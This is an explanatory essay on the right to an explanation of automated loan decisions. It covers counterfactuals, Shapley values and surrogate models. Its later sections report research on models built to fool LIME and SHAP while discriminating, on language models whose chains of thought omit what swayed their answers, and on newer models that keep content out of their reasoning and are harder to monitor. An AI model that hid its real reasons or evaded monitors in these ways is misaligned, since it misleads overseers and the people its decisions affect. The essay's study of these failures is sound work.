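Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue against the right more directly. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. In their view, each is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to achieve what its defenders want.

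In the loan case, an explanation may add little if the bank already lets the applicant check her data and appeal to a competent human. If the model is a large neural network, perhaps nobody can provide one. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) describes a persistent gap between what a meaningful legal right needs and what machine-learning systems can deliver. If the worry is discrimination, auditing ten thousand decisions will probably find more of it than explaining each decision to the applicant.

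An explanation can even leave people with less freedom. Pamuk imagines a child-protection system that tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as attend appointments, stop drinking or move house. The advice would help them if it was correct, but they could hardly refuse it and couldn't question why the changes mattered. The explanation would give the state more power over how they live.

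Karlan and Kugelberg allow some exceptions, such as when only an explanation would reveal that an individual decision was unjustified. They think such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

However, the fact that few people need a safeguard is a weak reason to reject it. Few people convicted of crimes are innocent, but everyone convicted should be able to appeal, because nobody knows in advance which of them are innocent. Similarly, the loan applicant can't tell that her case is an exception until she learns why the bank refused her. The cost of providing explanations matters too, but American lenders already have to give reasons for refusals.

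An audit is also no substitute for contesting a decision. Huang and Grote point out that the developer and the bank have to show that a model is reliable, whereas the person contesting a decision has to find the mistake herself. But they conclude that the most popular kind of explanation, which states what would have changed the result, is an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that people also need other evidence, and that the European right can cover any evidence that helps them understand how the decision was made. This broader right is easier to defend against the objection, though much of what it gives people is evidence rather than an explanation in the usual sense.

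### Asking a machine for its reasons

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, thinks the demand for explanations rests on a confusion. If a bank told a mortgage applicant that her short loan history made the difference, she could reasonably ask why that counted. A long history might be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it might just correlate with wealth, which would be a less fair basis for lending.

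Taylor argues that someone who asks for the reason behind a decision treats its source as a rational being like themselves. An automated system is not one, so asking for its reasons is like asking a cloud why it rained. Taylor recommends judging decisions by their effects. If a system consistently favours the rich or hampers social mobility, people can object without knowing why it does so. Taylor compares this to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists feel.

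The obvious answer is that the applicant is asking the bank, not the machine, and the bank has reasons for using the model and for the factors it lets the model consider. Taylor anticipates this and says that companies usually keep their reasons secret too. But a right to explanation is partly meant to end that secrecy, and Taylor accepts that people could reasonably ask a company for its reasons if it became more open. The objection is stronger in the case of the language model, because nobody at the bank decided that a gap in employment should count. The bank's only reason may be that the model predicts well, which again leaves the applicant with only the model's track record.

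An applicant sees only her own result, so judging a system by its outcomes requires someone else to collect and publish the figures. Even then, unequal refusal rates may be fair if one group has larger debts, and deciding whether they are fair requires knowing the reasons for the refusals. The figures also won't help the applicant plan her next application. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve fairness and autonomy.

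Taylor also objects that the right would require institutions to be far more open than anyone ever expected actuaries or bank managers to be. That would be a heavy burden, but it doesn't show that introducing the right would be wrong.

### When the criteria have to be discovered

Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) direct their argument at informed self-advocacy, the interest on which Vredenburgh bases the right to explanation. An explanation serves that interest only if it is reliable (it tracks the truth) and verifiable (someone else can check it). They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the criteria and can't state them in advance.

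When the law says a benefit goes to everyone below a certain income, a welfare office can explain its decisions in a way anyone can check without making them less accurate. A school choosing a head teacher has no such rule. If the committee must justify its choice in terms that outsiders can verify, it will tend to favour years of experience over a good but hard-to-prove impression of how a candidate handles people, and may appoint a worse head teacher as a result. Cordasco and Véliz find a similar trade-off in AI systems. They conclude that a general requirement for detailed explanations would make decisions worse, and that helping people advocate for themselves isn't enough on its own to justify a general right to such explanations.

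This argument is more careful than saying that accuracy is enough, because Cordasco and Véliz accept that organisations may still owe people explanations for the sake of legality, fairness or trust. Many of the decisions that matter most to people, such as those about benefits and taxes, have criteria set by law. The argument therefore largely preserves the right to an explanation where the state applies stated rules, which is where Vredenburgh's case for that right is among the strongest.

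Lending is a harder case because banks learn from data which borrowers repay, so the argument applies to them. A refused applicant would have to rely on another ground, such as the law requiring lenders to give reasons. Whether explanations make lending less accurate is an empirical question, and the studies Buijsman cites suggest that there is no general rule. If the loss of accuracy were small, the applicant could also argue that it was worth accepting. Societies accept some inaccuracy for the sake of fairness elsewhere, for example when courts exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally.

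### Is there a double standard?

Several of these arguments rest on a complaint about consistency, because people also explain themselves badly. Doctors can't always say why a treatment works, and a loan officer may not know why an applicant made a poor impression on her. Karlan and Kugelberg object that defenders of a right to an explanation demand extra justification for certain automated decisions but accept similar areas of social and natural science policy without it. Huang and Grote describe the worry that such a double standard would lead to badly designed institutions.

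Buijsman answers that human explanations don't have to be perfect to be useful. A colleague who hears a loan officer's reasons can judge whether they are good, even if the officer has left something out. Buijsman thinks people probably developed the habit of explaining important decisions because it leads to better ones. That is plausible, but he offers no direct evidence for it, and the experiments with AI explanations show that people can also accept bad advice because it comes with reasons.

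Taylor cites two philosophers, Günther and Kasirzadeh, who argued in 2022 that automated systems should meet a higher standard of transparency than people. One reason for a higher standard is that a fault in a widely used model can affect applicants at many banks at once, while a prejudiced loan officer can harm only the people whose applications she handles. This reason would not apply to a model that decides very few cases.

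The complaint also doesn't apply to every version of the right, since American credit law and Vredenburgh's argument apply whether a person or a machine made the decision. It applies better to the GDPR, whose right to an explanation doesn't cover a loan officer's hunch, even though the hunch may be no easier to understand than a neural network. Legislators could remove that inconsistency by requiring the loan officer to give reasons too, and the bank would still have to explain its model.

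## How is a single automated decision explained, and what does the explanation leave out?

When a bank explains its model to a refused applicant, it usually explains only the decision about her. The main methods are easiest to follow on a scorecard small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a lender approves an application if

2 × income + years in job − 3 × debt ≥ 60

where income and debt are in thousands. The applicant has an income of 30, has spent 2 years in her job and owes 4. She scores 60 + 2 − 12 = 50, so the lender refuses her.

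Anyone who knows this rule can explain the refusal. Nobody can write down the rule a large neural network follows, but a lender can still submit altered applications to the model and see how its output changes. Most post-hoc explanations use some version of this method.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states a change in the applicant's details that would have changed the result. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people these explanations so that they could understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time, without needing to know how the model works internally.

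To find a counterfactual, software searches for an imaginary applicant x′ who gets the required score and differs as little as possible from the real applicant x:

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's score for the imaginary applicant and y′ is the required score, 60. The first term grows as the score moves away from 60, and λ sets its weight. In practice, the software keeps raising λ until the score is close enough to 60. The second term, d, is the distance between the two applicants.

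The refused applicant is 10 points short. If she changes only one thing, she needs one of these:

Income: 10 ÷ 2 = 5 more, for a total of 35

Debt: 10 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.33 less, which leaves 0.67

Both statements are true, and which one the software reports depends on how it measures distance. A thousand in income and a thousand in debt may not be equally large changes, so Wachter and colleagues divide each change by that factor's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much it typically varies among applicants. For income, the MAD is the median of the distances between each applicant's income and the median income.

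d(x, x′) = sum over all factors k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

If the MAD is 10 for income and 2 for debt, the income change has a distance of 0.5 and the debt change a distance of 1.67, so the software reports the income change. If the same person applies to another lender that uses the same rule, but whose applicants have MADs of 4 for income and 3 for debt, the distances are 1.25 and 1.11, so the software reports the debt change.

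Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a small neural network, with 941 weights, that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance-exam score and race. A cruder measure of distance produced impossible students, including one with a grade-point average of 8.4 on a scale that normally ends at 4. The MAD version gave short, usable answers. For example, one black student's predicted grade would have been average if the student had scored 33.5 on the exam and been white, which revealed that the network used race. But a counterfactual that doesn't mention race can't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the factors that affected the output.

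### Shapley values

A lender can also give each input factor, or "feature", a number for how much it raised or lowered the score. Computer scientists call this feature attribution. The most popular numbers are Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. SHAP is the standard method for computing Shapley values for a model.

The calculation has to compare the refused applicant with someone. If the average applicant has an income of 35, 5 years in the job and a debt of 2, the starting score is 70 + 5 − 6 = 69. The refused applicant's details then replace the average applicant's, one at a time. Her income takes the score from 69 to 59, her years in the job take it to 56, and her debt takes it to 50. The Shapley values are therefore −10 for income, −3 for years in the job and −6 for debt, which add up to −19, the whole gap between 69 and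 50.

With this rule the order of the replacements makes no difference, but with most complex models it does. Suppose the lender also deducts 6 points from anyone who owes more than 3 and has spent less than 3 years in the job. The refused applicant now scores 44. Neither fact triggers the deduction alone, so whichever detail comes later in the order gets the blame for it. A Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

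φⱼ = sum over all sets J without j of [|J|! × (n − |J| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(J and j) − v(J)]

J is a set of factors that already have the refused applicant's values, v(J) is the score at that point, and n is the number of factors. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in J come before factor j. Three factors have six possible orders, and debt comes after years in three of them, so debt and years each get half of the deduction. The values become −10 for income, −6 for years and −9 for debt.

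The choice of comparison can change the main reason for a refusal. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that the official commentary on Regulation B, the American rule on credit refusals, suggests two ways to find the principal reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. Suppose those who only just passed have an average income of 31, 7 years in the job and a debt of 3, which gives a score of 60. Under the original rule, the results are:

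| Input factor | Refused applicant | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | −10 | −2 |
| Years in job | 2 | −3 | −5 |
| Debt | 4 | −6 | −3 |
| Total | | −19 | −10 |

The lender could truthfully tell her that the main reason was her income, or that it was her length of employment.

### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. Vredenburgh relies on surrogates that imitate a neural network for all applicants, and a well-known method called LIME builds one only for cases close to the person who asks. It makes up applicants who differ slightly from her, runs them all through the lender's model, and fits a simple formula to the answers. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the task like this:

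arg min over g: sum over made-up applicants x′ of [f(x′) − g(x′)]² × π(x′) + Ω(g)

The lender's model is f and the surrogate is g. The weight π(x′) makes close cases count for more, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity, such as the number of factors g uses. A common version of SHAP uses the same formula with different choices of π and Ω.

For the loan rule, LIME would find the weights 2, 1 and −3, because the rule is a weighted sum. It does worse when an input's effect on the score changes with the input's size. Suppose the lender ignores debts up to 5 thousand and deducts 8 points for every thousand above that. A surrogate fitted to applicants who owe between 3 and 5 thousand would give debt no weight. The applicant, who owes 4 thousand, might conclude that it was safe to borrow another 2 thousand, but would lose 8 points by doing so. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026)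 attributes such failures to building a surrogate only from a model's inputs and outputs, so better engineering won't remove them.

Counterfactuals have an advantage because the lender can check one by running the changed application through the real model. An explanation from a surrogate describes a different model, so it is faithful only as far as the two models agree.

### Which reason, and is it a good one?

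The applicant would also have passed with ten more years in her job, so the lender has at least three true explanations to choose from. Barocas and colleagues note that the two usual styles of explanation serve different purposes. A counterfactual identifies the easiest thing to change, while a principal reason under American law is closer to the applicant's worst failing. The easiest change may be less important to know. If a decision depended mainly on something she can't alter, such as her race, a counterfactual about her debts would hide that and suggest that she could have changed the outcome.

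The choice also gives the lender power. Real lenders also set interest rates, and Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender could tell the applicant how to qualify for the loan that earns the lender the most. She might never learn that different changes would have got her a cheaper one.

Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several counterfactuals, which would help. But Barocas and colleagues point out that lenders that want to keep their models secret have a reason to resist. In the loan example, three counterfactuals are enough to reveal the rule to an applicant who knows it is a weighted sum. If 5 more in income, 3.33 less in debt and 10 more years all have the same effect, the weights must be in the ratio 2 to 3 to 1.

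None of these explanations shows whether the weights are justified. A Shapley value of −6 for debt follows from the lender's decision to deduct three points for every thousand owed, but it doesn't explain why the deduction should be three. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) argues that technical explanations of credit scores therefore often amount to a "regulatory fiction", in which the firm formally complies but the consumer learns little she can use. Someone who learns that her age contributed 40% towards a rejection still doesn't know whether the lender was entitled to count it. Górski would read the European right to an explanation as covering a legal justification as well as a technical account. The criticism that people can't act on what they learn is fair for Shapley values, but less so for a counterfactual that states the income needed for approval.

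The explanations also assume the data are correct. Suppose the applicant earns 36 but someone mistyped it as 30. Her true score is 72 + 2 − 12 = 62, so she should have passed. Whether she finds out depends on which explanation she gets. "You would have passed with an income of 35 instead of 30" would alert her to the error, and Wachter and colleagues list this kind of check among the main uses of counterfactuals. She would not learn of it from "You would have passed with a debt of 0.67", or from a figure of −10 for income on its own. Huang and Grote doubt that counterfactuals are a good way to find such errors, and propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own.

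### Advice that fails in practice

A person who acts on a counterfactual can't always change one factor alone. Barocas and colleagues illustrate this with income and length of employment. If the applicant takes a new job that pays 35, her years in the job drop to zero, and she scores 70 + 0 − 12 = 58. The lender refuses her again although she did what it suggested. If she stays in her current job for two years and gets a raise to 34, she scores 68 + 4 − 12 = 60 and passes, with a smaller raise than the lender said she needed.

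She may also overshoot. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so someone who takes the advice to stay longer could stay too long. Lenders also regularly retrain their models, so the rule may have changed by the time she reapplies. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. A lender would then have to approve anyone who made the recommended change, even if its current model would reject them.

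### What the mathematics rules out

Under the loan rule, an applicant whose income has a Shapley value of −10 can correctly infer that a higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that this inference cannot be relied on for more flexible models.

Two models that use only income can both give 60 points for an income of 30,000 and 70 points for the average income of 35,000, so for an applicant who earns 30,000 the Shapley value is −10 in both. The first model's score rises steadily, by 2 points per thousand. The second model's score falls from 60 to 56 as income goes from 30,000 to 32,000, then climbs to 70 at 35,000. Earning 1,000 more would help her under the first model and hurt her under the second, and she can't tell from the −10 which one the lender uses.

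The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. The values must add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average score (completeness), and if the factors don't interact, each value must depend only on that factor's own part of the model (linearity). SHAP has both. For any attribution and any behaviour close to the applicant, a moderately flexible class of models contains one that combines them. Any test that uses only the attribution to tell whether a raise would help or hurt must therefore satisfy

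specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose the test has at least a 70% chance of recognising each model in which a raise hurts. Then for some models in which a raise helps, its chance of recognising them is 30% or less, which is no better than random guessing.

This result describes the worst case, and the methods might do better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on eight standard datasets, training ten neural networks on each. SHAP was close to random guessing at predicting whether raising an input factor would raise the output. LIME and other methods that look only at nearby cases could do better on simple tables of data, but none of the methods did much better than chance on images. The practical advice is to skip the attribution and test the model directly, by changing the factor many times and recording the results.

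Counterfactuals have a similar limit. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases, beyond what the decision itself shows. They proved that counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, and that SHAP values are uninformative if it could be any decision tree. Both become informative once the model is known to be simple, for example a tree with few levels or a function whose score can't change faster than a certain rate. These methods therefore guarantee least for complex models, which most need explaining. An applicant who learns that she would pass with an income of 35 can't infer that she would pass with 36, unless she has some other reason to think that the model is simple.

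A lender could supply the missing information. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample card for a decision tree trained on German credit data. The basic advice to the refused applicant is to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. The card adds that this works only as long as she doesn't open a checking account, a condition few people would guess. It also says that more savings will do no harm, that her housing makes no difference, and that a new job or another dependant might change the result. For a more erratic model, the card might have to say that the advice is safe only if almost nothing else changes, which would be accurate but not very helpful.

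### Equally accurate models, different reasons

Even a perfect explanation of the lender's model may reflect an arbitrary choice of model. Suppose that among the lender's customers, people with longer in the job earn more, and typical income is 15 plus 4 for every year. The lender could then use another rule:

income + 5 × years in job − 3 × debt + 15 ≥ 60

Both rules give the same score to a customer with the typical income for her years in the job, so they could be equally accurate. The refused applicant scores 43 under the second rule and is refused again. But her Shapley values against the average applicant are now −5 for income, −15 for years and −6 for debt, so the main reason is now her time in the job rather than her income.

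*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that this problem is unavoidable when input factors are correlated and several models are equally good. No ranking of the factors can be accurate for each model, stay the same across models, and place every factor. If one model relies more on income and another more on years, the ranking must change between them, be wrong about one of them, or leave the two factors unranked.

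The lender could answer that it used only one of these models and has explained that one correctly. This is a fair reply if the applicant wants to know what caused her refusal, but a weaker one if she wants to know what makes people good borrowers, since the lender's own data don't support one answer more than the other.

### Explanations that hide discrimination

A dishonest lender could hide discrimination from LIME and SHAP, as Slack and colleagues showed. They built models that decided purely by race or gender, using data on criminal defendants, on crime in American communities and on German borrowers. LIME and SHAP explain a model largely by testing it on artificial cases, so the researchers made their models behave harmlessly on those cases while still discriminating against real people. In their main results, neither method flagged race or gender as important for anyone in the test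 data.

The experiment shows that such deception is possible, not that lenders practise it. But Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue in *Post-hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that most people who ask for an explanation have interests opposed to those of the organisation providing it, which might therefore manipulate the explanation. They conclude that post-hoc methods can't achieve the law's objectives. An outside auditor who can only submit cases and read the outputs faces the same problem. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommends that auditors examine the model's weights directly, or accept that an audit from outside can't certify a model as fair.

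### Can an explanation show that a refusal was wrong?

Suppose LIME indicates that the applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. She might challenge the refusal on the grounds that this is absurd. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* proves that even if she is right, she has shown only that the model makes a mistake somewhere near her case, and the mistake may concern someone else. A counterfactual explanation might instead reveal that the lender refuses people with an income of 34.9 and accepts otherwise identical people with 35. If the two should get the same answer, one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval. Since nearly every model makes mistakes somewhere, the lender has little reason to reverse its decision.

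The paper identifies other evidence that would be a good reason. One kind is proof that the data were wrong, along with the model's result for the correct data, such as the score of 62 for an income of 36. Another is a relevant fact that the model did not use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job.

The third comes from equally good models. Suppose the lender trains 100 of them in the same way, varying only choices that its data can't settle, and 60 refuse the applicant while 40 accept her. Whichever answer is right, at least 40 of the models are wrong about her:

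chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong ≥ min(60%, 40%) = 40%

"Right" here means what her data justify, since nobody can know yet whether she would repay. The calculation also assumes that the data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model. Even so, a 40% chance of error is far more relevant to her challenge than a list of Shapley values. Calculating that chance would cost the lender more, because the lender would have to train and check many models instead of one.

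It is still disputed whether popular explanation methods meet the legal standard. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) is fairly favourable to them. It translates the Act's duties into technical requirements, such as faithfulness and robustness, and ranks SHAP, counterfactual tools and other methods by their potential to meet them. The ranking can help a lender choose a method, but a method's faithfulness also depends on the model it is explaining. A surrogate technique that would be exact for the loan rule could be badly wrong for a neural network. The EU court's test requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", so a lender would have to show that the explanation matches its own model in the applicant's case.

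That is even harder for a bank whose language model reads her whole file. The loan rule has only three numbers to vary, while her file has thousands of words. Wachter and colleagues warned that with images, changes too small for people to see can completely alter a network's output, and that counterfactuals were not yet reliable for such data. If rewording one sentence of her letter would have changed "decline" to "approve", the bank could truthfully tell her so, but she still wouldn't know why the model declined her application.

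## Can a language model explain its own decisions?

A bank can ask a language model why it declined the applicant, which takes less work than testing altered versions of her file. The model will answer within seconds, in clear prose that refers to her bank statements.

That answer is new text. The software adds the question after the file and the word "decline", and the network continues from there without looking up a record of how "decline" came about. The explanation may still be accurate, because the network processes the same file and the patterns that led to the refusal may also shape the explanation. But training mostly rewards text that resembles what people write or that people rate highly, and people who explain a refused loan usually mention debts. If the bank had replaced "decline" with "approve" before asking, the model would probably have written reasons for approving her.

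### Reasoning written before the decision

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called a chain of thought. The software feeds each token of this text back into the network, so the text can affect the decision, unlike a rationale written after the decision is made.

A model may be unable to solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning. Its network has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence for each token. For a longer calculation, it has to write intermediate results into the text, much as a person does long division on paper. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives this as a reason to expect long chains of reasoning to be visible.

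A loan decision may not be hard in this sense. If a model can get from the file to "decline" within its layers, the reasoning it writes may contribute nothing to the decision. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) cites an experiment in which Boppana and colleagues measured activity inside models and found that the models often settled on an answer early but kept producing reasoning.

### Tests with misleading hints

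Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing something in the input that shouldn't matter. If the answer changes, they check whether the explanation mentions what they changed. Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), they added cues to prompts, such as a remark attributing one of the answers to an authority. The cues changed the models' answers, but the explanations didn't mention the cues.

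Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* applied the method to models trained to reason at length, inserting six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Rewarding the models for correct answers improved these rates a little, then stopped helping. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

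Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each of 498 questions went through these steps:

1. The model answers the question without a hint and chooses, say, B.
2. The model gets the same question with a hint towards a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model now chooses C, Young counts the hint as having influenced it.
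4. Another language model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it openly relies on the hint.

Of 10,276 answers influenced by a hint, 69.7% came with reasoning that acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was not consistently higher for larger models. It was 79.4% when the hint was a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 35.5% when the hint was a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

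These percentages also depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 74.8% of the time in this test, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's. According to Young, the likely reasons are that the hints were blunter, the model may have been a newer version, and the judge had a looser standard for what counted as an acknowledgement. In Young's own data, classifying the responses differently raised the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. So no single figure is a general measure of how far people can trust a model's reasoning. Still, even the more generous method found no acknowledgement in about one case in six.

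### A loan decision that changed with one sentence

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on tasks closer to assessing a loan file than exam questions with planted hints are: hiring, university admissions and 2,500 synthetic loan applications.

In one test item, Claude Sonnet 4 received two versions of an application from a "Miguel Garcia" that differed only in a sentence about his religious affiliation. The model rejected one and approved the other. In its reasoning for the rejection, it treated his debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, but in its reasoning for the approval, it held that his creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not mention religion as a factor in either case.

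A single pair proves little, because a model's output can also change by chance. The researchers therefore made the same kind of change to all 2,500 applications and compared the flips in each direction. If religion had no effect, the two numbers should roughly balance. They didn't:

(flips favouring a minority religion − flips against it) ÷ all applications = 0.037

The gap amounts to about 90 extra approvals. If religion made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large roughly once in a million attempts. The model cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

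Gemma 3 27B also approved applications written in a formal tone 4.4 percentage points more often, and those suggesting good English 4.8 points more often, mostly without citing either as a reason. If the woman who wrote to the bank about the gap in her employment was rejected partly because her letter was too informal, the explanation she received might mention only her debts.

The effects are small and not necessarily all unfair, since Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions. Language models wrote the altered applications and may sometimes have changed more than the intended detail. A quality check removed 42% of the factors the researchers had planned to test, but it may have missed some flawed ones. All seven models date from 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

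Both explanations of the Garcia decisions were reasonable, which should worry a bank. A loan officer who read only one would have found nothing wrong with it, because the problem became visible only when someone compared the two.

### What the bank gets to read

A reasoning model writes its chain of thought first and then a separate answer, which may include reasons. A refusal letter would normally draw on the answer. Young searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading one:

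| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the chain of thought and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the chain of thought | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

In the extreme case, GPT-OSS-120B, none of the 819 answers contained such words, although 93% of the chains of thought did. The search is crude, because words on the list such as "source" or "consistent" can appear for unrelated reasons, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

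So the bank would do better to read the chain of thought, but it may not have access to it. *Beyond Training* (2026) tabulates what developers promise deployers in their documentation. OpenAI provides summaries of its models' reasoning and withholds the full text. Anthropic has settings for showing the full text or a summary, but omits the reasoning by default for its Fable and Mythos models. A summary is also generated text, and it could leave out the sentence that mattered to the applicant.

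### Incomplete or unfaithful?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint tests are too strict. A network spreads its computation over a vast number of activations, and any verbal explanation has to leave most of them out. An explanation that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete without being unfaithful.

They ran other tests on chains of thought that had failed the hint test. One replaces the whole chain with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the text was contributing to the answer. In many settings more than a fifth of the failed chains passed this test, and for one small model with one kind of hint the figure was 60%. They also found that a hint can change the answer by changing the model's written reasoning, even when that reasoning never mentions the hint.

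Something like that may have happened to Garcia. The sentence about religion could have tilted the description of his debts, and that description could have led to the refusal. The explanation "Your debts are too high" would then give a real cause of the decision but leave out what he most needed to know. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes "process", meaning which steps a model took, from "influence", meaning why it gave that answer. Good evidence of process may satisfy a developer who is checking a model's mathematics, but an applicant who suspects discrimination is asking about influence.

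Zaman and Srivastava also had models explain the same answer many times. With the professor hint, one small model had a chance of nearly 90% of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that many omissions come from limited space. That may be right, but it is little comfort to someone who receives one letter. Suppose each explanation has only a 15% chance of mentioning the hint, independently of the others:

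chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts = 1 − 0.85¹⁶ ≈ 93%

So a model could score very well on this measure even if 85% of its explanations left out the hint. Extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in the question's formatting or data tags.

### Newer models can do more without writing it down

Even an incomplete chain of thought can be good evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reading it can be far more effective for detecting misbehaviour than looking only at a model's actions and outputs, and that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) reported that models had trouble shaping this text on request. The text is better evidence when the model can't easily adjust it.

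Both reasons for confidence weakened during 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, studies monitorability. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In December, the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. The underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected.

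One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without any written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model the institute had tested before got beyond problems of about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a separate test with a wider range of tasks. It estimates the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time without written reasoning. That length is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because the model solved nearly everything in the test. The same researchers had earlier forecast that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

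A mathematics problem and a loan file are hard to compare, but if a loan officer could assess the file in half an hour, a model of this kind may be able to decide without writing down any of the reasoning that mattered. The argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning is still sound, but it covers fewer tasks than it did a year ago. Ordinary decisions about people are probably among the first it will no longer cover.

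The institute also told models to keep particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that this finding is limited to tests with explicit instructions, and that the institute gave no figures on how common such behaviour is in ordinary use. The finding doesn't show that a bank's model is hiding its reasons, but it does mean that a factor's absence from the written reasoning is weaker evidence that the model didn't use it.

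OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, reports that models that predict text better after their initial training can do more without written reasoning, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. The researchers call measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. OpenAI has already observed a "substantial decrease" in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models, according to documentation quoted by The Stack, a technology news site. This report is more believable because developers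 have little to gain from announcing such a decrease.

### Can training make the reasoning more informative?

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its own output. They measure this as mutual information:

I(reasoning; output) = H(output) − H(output given the reasoning)

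H stands for uncertainty. Suppose a bank refuses half of its applicants. Before reading the reasoning, someone guessing the result of one application has 1 bit of uncertainty, as with a coin toss. The reasoning carries 1 bit of information if it always lets her predict the decision, because it removes all of that uncertainty, and none if it never helps.

The researchers tried this training on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less informative, and monitorability improved in all three. In models they had not altered this way, the training made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. This is good evidence that developers could slow or partly reverse the decline.

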